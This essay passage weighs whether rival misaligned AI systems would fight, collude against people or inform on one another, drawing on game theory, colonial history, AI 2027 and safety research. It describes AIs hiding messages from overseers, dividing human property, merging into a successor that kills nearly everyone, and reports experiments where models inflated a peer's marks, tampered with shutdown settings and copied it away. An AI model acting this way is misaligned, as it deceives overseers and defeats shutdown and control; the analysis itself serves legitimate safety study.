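Nuclear weapons could make some attacks take much longer. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable another country's arsenal before that country noticed, partly because governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. This would do more to protect a Chinese system from an American one than to protect the systems of two California companies from each other.

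A leader might also decide that an attack is too risky. If victory is worth 100 to it, peace 60 and a failed attack 20, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If a failed attack is worth 50 because the punishment would be light, a chance above 20% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that other systems could punish a failed attacker by refusing to trade with it. They also expect fewer attacks when there are more rivals, since an attacker that wants to rule alone has to beat all of them. With an 80% chance against each of five rivals, it would beat all five only 33% of the time.

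### The argument from shared law

If several systems survive and settle their disputes by law, the same law might protect people. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2009 in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, where he asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. One reason is that blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. He first used the example in 1994, in an essay about computer copies of human minds, and later applied it to robots.

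Hanson points out that everyone else could already band together to rob retirees. But the robbers would first have to agree on a plan, and that agreement would make the next robbery easier to organise, so each robber would have more reason to fear being a victim later. If the targets lived and worked among the robbers, they would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate against whoever proposed it, or suggest robbing someone else.

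This protection depends on how much each AI system expects to lose in a later robbery. If each system could gain 2 by helping to rob people but then faced a 10% chance of losing 50 to a later robbery, its expected loss of 5 would exceed its gain, and it should leave people alone. If it put that chance at only 3%, its expected loss would be 1.5, and it would expect a net gain from robbing them.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose if property stops being safe. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His example is Alaska, whose private wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it all. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would then be secure, and people would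 stop working and investing.

As evidence, Guive Assadi cites the Bolsheviks, who took over Russian industry and seized peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. He says in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures were not the only cause.

Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will want human labour, but Assadi's argument works even if the systems don't. People could live on rents and dividends after their work had become worthless. But people who own no land or shares would have no such income, and AI systems could let them starve without breaking any property law, so people with property would have to support everyone else.

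### Whether the law could exclude only people

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, so systems that still worked would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi asked him to imagine several kinds of AI, from weak to very capable. The weak ones may still earn a living today, but they can expect better systems to replace them. They will then produce nothing, like people, and have only their savings to live on, so the rule would endanger them too.

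This reply assumes that AI systems go out of date. Filan thought developers might build systems that are easy to upgrade, and Assadi answered that people might be upgraded as well. Filan also imagined a group of systems that did 60% of all the work and were so advanced that nothing would ever replace them. Assadi thought even they might spare people, because the weaker systems that did the remaining 40% could go on strike if they saw people being robbed. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could kill the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weak systems might destroy the computers first. They agreed that nobody knows how easy this would be.

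Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Even if robbing people made no sense for any system, each might have a 0.5% chance of trying it. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would try would be 63%, and after the first robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought the systems might police one another. He put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction at 5% to 10% if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. His main worry was a single system that could do everything it needed by itself.

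Governments have often robbed one group without frightening everyone else. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned businesses, and in December 1918 it auctioned off the American branch of the drug company Bayer. In 1942, it forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, most of them American citizens. Many lost their farms and shops. Other Americans went on working and investing, presumably because they didn't expect the same treatment.

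People feel safer when the victims are clearly different from them, and few divisions are clearer than the one between people and machines. Assadi replies that most such divisions never lead to war, and that people and AI systems may belong to mixed groups that compete with other mixed groups. He also thinks that treating AI systems as property would sharpen the division by giving them a common grievance. But both American seizures happened in wartime. A law that AI systems respect in peace may therefore protect people least when the systems are fighting and people seem to belong to the enemy.

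### How rivals have divided other people's land

Kokotajlo expects rival AI systems to cut people out of their deals, even if the systems compete furiously. He compares people's position to that of the nations that Europeans colonised. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. In his example, a Native American is disastrously wrong to expect that his nation will be safe if it signs treaties and relies on the laws that Europeans use with one another.

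In 1898, Britain and France nearly went to war after their troops confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan. France withdrew, and in March 1899 the two governments agreed on a boundary between their zones of influence. Five years later, France accepted Britain's control of Egypt, and Britain agreed not to obstruct France in Morocco. The 1904 agreement helped turn the old enemies into allies, but Egyptians and Moroccans had no say in it.

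Two rival AI systems may be able to reach an otherwise impossible deal by taking something from people. In Fearon's model, suppose systems A and B are competing for a prize worth 1. A puts its chance of winning at 0.70, B puts its own at 0.40, and each would lose 0.02 by fighting. A therefore wants at least 0.68 and B at least 0.38. That adds up to 1.06, which is more than the prize is worth, so they cannot settle. If they also take something worth 0.10 from people, they have 1.10 to share and can both be satisfied. This works only if a war would destroy what people own. If the winner could seize it intact, both sides would expect more from fighting, and there would still be no deal.

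Colonised peoples mostly stood outside European law, so Hanson and Assadi can argue that AI systems developed within human institutions would behave differently. Poland is a harder case for them because it was an old European kingdom with treaties and ambassadors. By 1772, Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers took land from Poland instead of fighting over Russia's gains. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory, and its neighbours had taken the rest by 1795.

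Rivalry has also protected weaker countries. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896, Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of its central river valley, since each preferred an independent Siam to one ruled by the other. Siam survived, but between 1893 and 1909 it had to give up Laos and other territories. People might survive in the same way if they held something that each AI system would let them keep but would not let its rival take.

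Assadi thinks people who worry about AI exaggerate how much conquerors took. Some Indian princes, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. His clearest case of total dispossession is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where colonists killed many of the islanders and moved the rest to a penal settlement. The technological gap there was enormous, and the two sides shared no legal system. He expects AI systems that develop gradually within human law to treat people better.

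The Cherokee shared a legal system with the Americans, at least in part. They had treaties with the United States, had taken up modern farming, and won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832. The government still drove them from their land in 1838, and thousands died. Assadi argues that this also hurt Americans, because other Native nations learned not to trust them and later wars became more costly. That is plausible, but the later harm to Americans didn't protect the Cherokee. Similarly, an AI system could kill people and find out only afterward that this was a mistake.

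### Why AI systems might ally against people

Some people hope to stay safe by playing misaligned systems off against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail because the systems could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. In its analogy, a tribesman offers to help one of two colonial powers against the other. The powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but their officials meet all the time. The tribesman loses because, between his visits, the officials drop hints, work out what he has promised each side, and make each other better offers.

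The gap between AI systems and people could be far wider. If two systems exchange an offer every second and a government takes a day to answer, they can exchange 86,400 offers before it replies. A government could forbid them to communicate, but according to the essay, very capable systems would probably hide messages in ordinary text. The essay also suggests that systems might reason so similarly that they could predict each other and act together without any messages. This second idea is much more speculative, and the argument about speed doesn't depend on it.

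Rival AI systems that reach a deal must also trust each other to keep it. The essay suggests that they could build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own and hand their resources over to it. *AI 2027* includes a deal of this kind in the ending where nobody slows the race down. In 2029, the United States and China sign what looks like a peace treaty, which their AI systems helped negotiate. A new system called Consensus-1 is supposed to enforce the treaty, but it actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems. The human signatories, who have no other part in the settlement, don't understand this. The two countries avoid a war, but Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone the following year.

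Such a successor would be hard to build. Each side would have to check that the other had hidden nothing in it, and Assadi doubts that they could, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. *AI 2027 Response* questions whether Agent-4, an earlier system in the story, would be eager to create its own replacement. Agreeing to a replacement that also served a rival's goals would be a bigger sacrifice. But AI systems may be able to settle with a simpler agreement, as Britain and France did when they ended their dispute over the Nile by drawing a line on a map.

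A reader of the essay about misaligned systems expected a different alliance. Systems with random goals conflict with each other as much as with people, so those that care about people at least a little might form a coalition around that shared concern. The rest would then have to form their own coalition, much as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. People would then have allies but would also be in the middle of a war.

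Even if rival AI systems don't ally against people, people could suffer because neither side has a reason to limit the fighting. Goldstein notes that enemies find it easier to agree on limits when both have the same things to protect. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, so he expects them and humanity to struggle to agree to spare either. By the same reasoning, two AI systems might agree to spare each other's data centres but not towns. They would have more reason to spare towns if each depended on a different human population or cared about one.

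### Whether an AI system would inform on a plot

While people can still switch AI systems off, any systems plotting against people have to keep the plot secret. If each of ten systems independently has a 5% chance of informing people, the plot has a 60% chance of staying secret. With 50 systems, that chance falls to 8%. But a thousand copies of one model might all make the same choice, so counting copies could give people false confidence.

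People could make a system more likely to inform on the plot by offering a reward. If a system thinks the plot has a 40% chance of success, and would gain 100 from success and nothing from failure, its expected gain from joining is 40. It would do better to inform for a guaranteed reward of 50. It might also inform quickly, in case another system does so first.

Governments use this method against companies that secretly fix prices. The United States offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess. In the late 1990s, the French company Rhône-Poulenc informed on an international vitamin cartel. Two other members, Roche of Switzerland and BASF of Germany, agreed to pay fines of $500 million and $225 million. However, the cartel had already been operating for most of a decade, and an AI plot might need only a few weeks.

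An AI informer would have to trust people to keep their promise, even though it had just shown them how dangerous such systems can be. People would also have to judge whether its story was true. To get a rival deleted, a system could falsely accuse it of plotting, and investigators who couldn't follow what either system was doing might punish the wrong one.

Researchers have tried to make one AI system a dependable check on another. For *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had one copy of the language model GPT-4 write programs while another looked for deliberately hidden flaws. The copies might cooperate to let flaws through, so the researchers proposed mixing in programs with flaws they knew about. A monitor that ignored one of these flaws would be caught. This works only if the monitor can't tell the planted flaws from the other copy's, which would be harder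 to ensure with more capable systems.

### What experiments on AI models have found

The most direct evidence that a model may protect another model comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues. They gave models from several developers routine tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect it, but some gave it better marks than it deserved, tampered with the shutdown settings or copied it to another computer. The models did this more for a model they had worked well with before.

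That is a reason not to assume that one AI system will report another. But these models were not rivals, and protecting a former partner is different from making a deal with an enemy. The models might also have been imitating loyalty between human colleagues in their training data. The researchers built the situations to bring out this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

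In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between models from different companies. Google's models exploited trusting opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. Models from different developers can therefore cooperate without any special loyalty to AI, but how much they cooperate varies by developer.

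The tournaments had no human player whose share the models could split between themselves. A closer test would give two models conflicting goals and let them settle by taking money from a person. The person could also make offers, but would reply more slowly than the models. The experiment could also vary whether one model could report the other, and whether it had reason to believe the person would reward it for doing so.

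Models may also favour AI over people without planning to. Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between items, such as products or research papers, where a person had described one and a language model had described the other. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. This looks like a preference for a writing style rather than an alliance, but it could still leave people worse off when AI systems decide whom to trade with.
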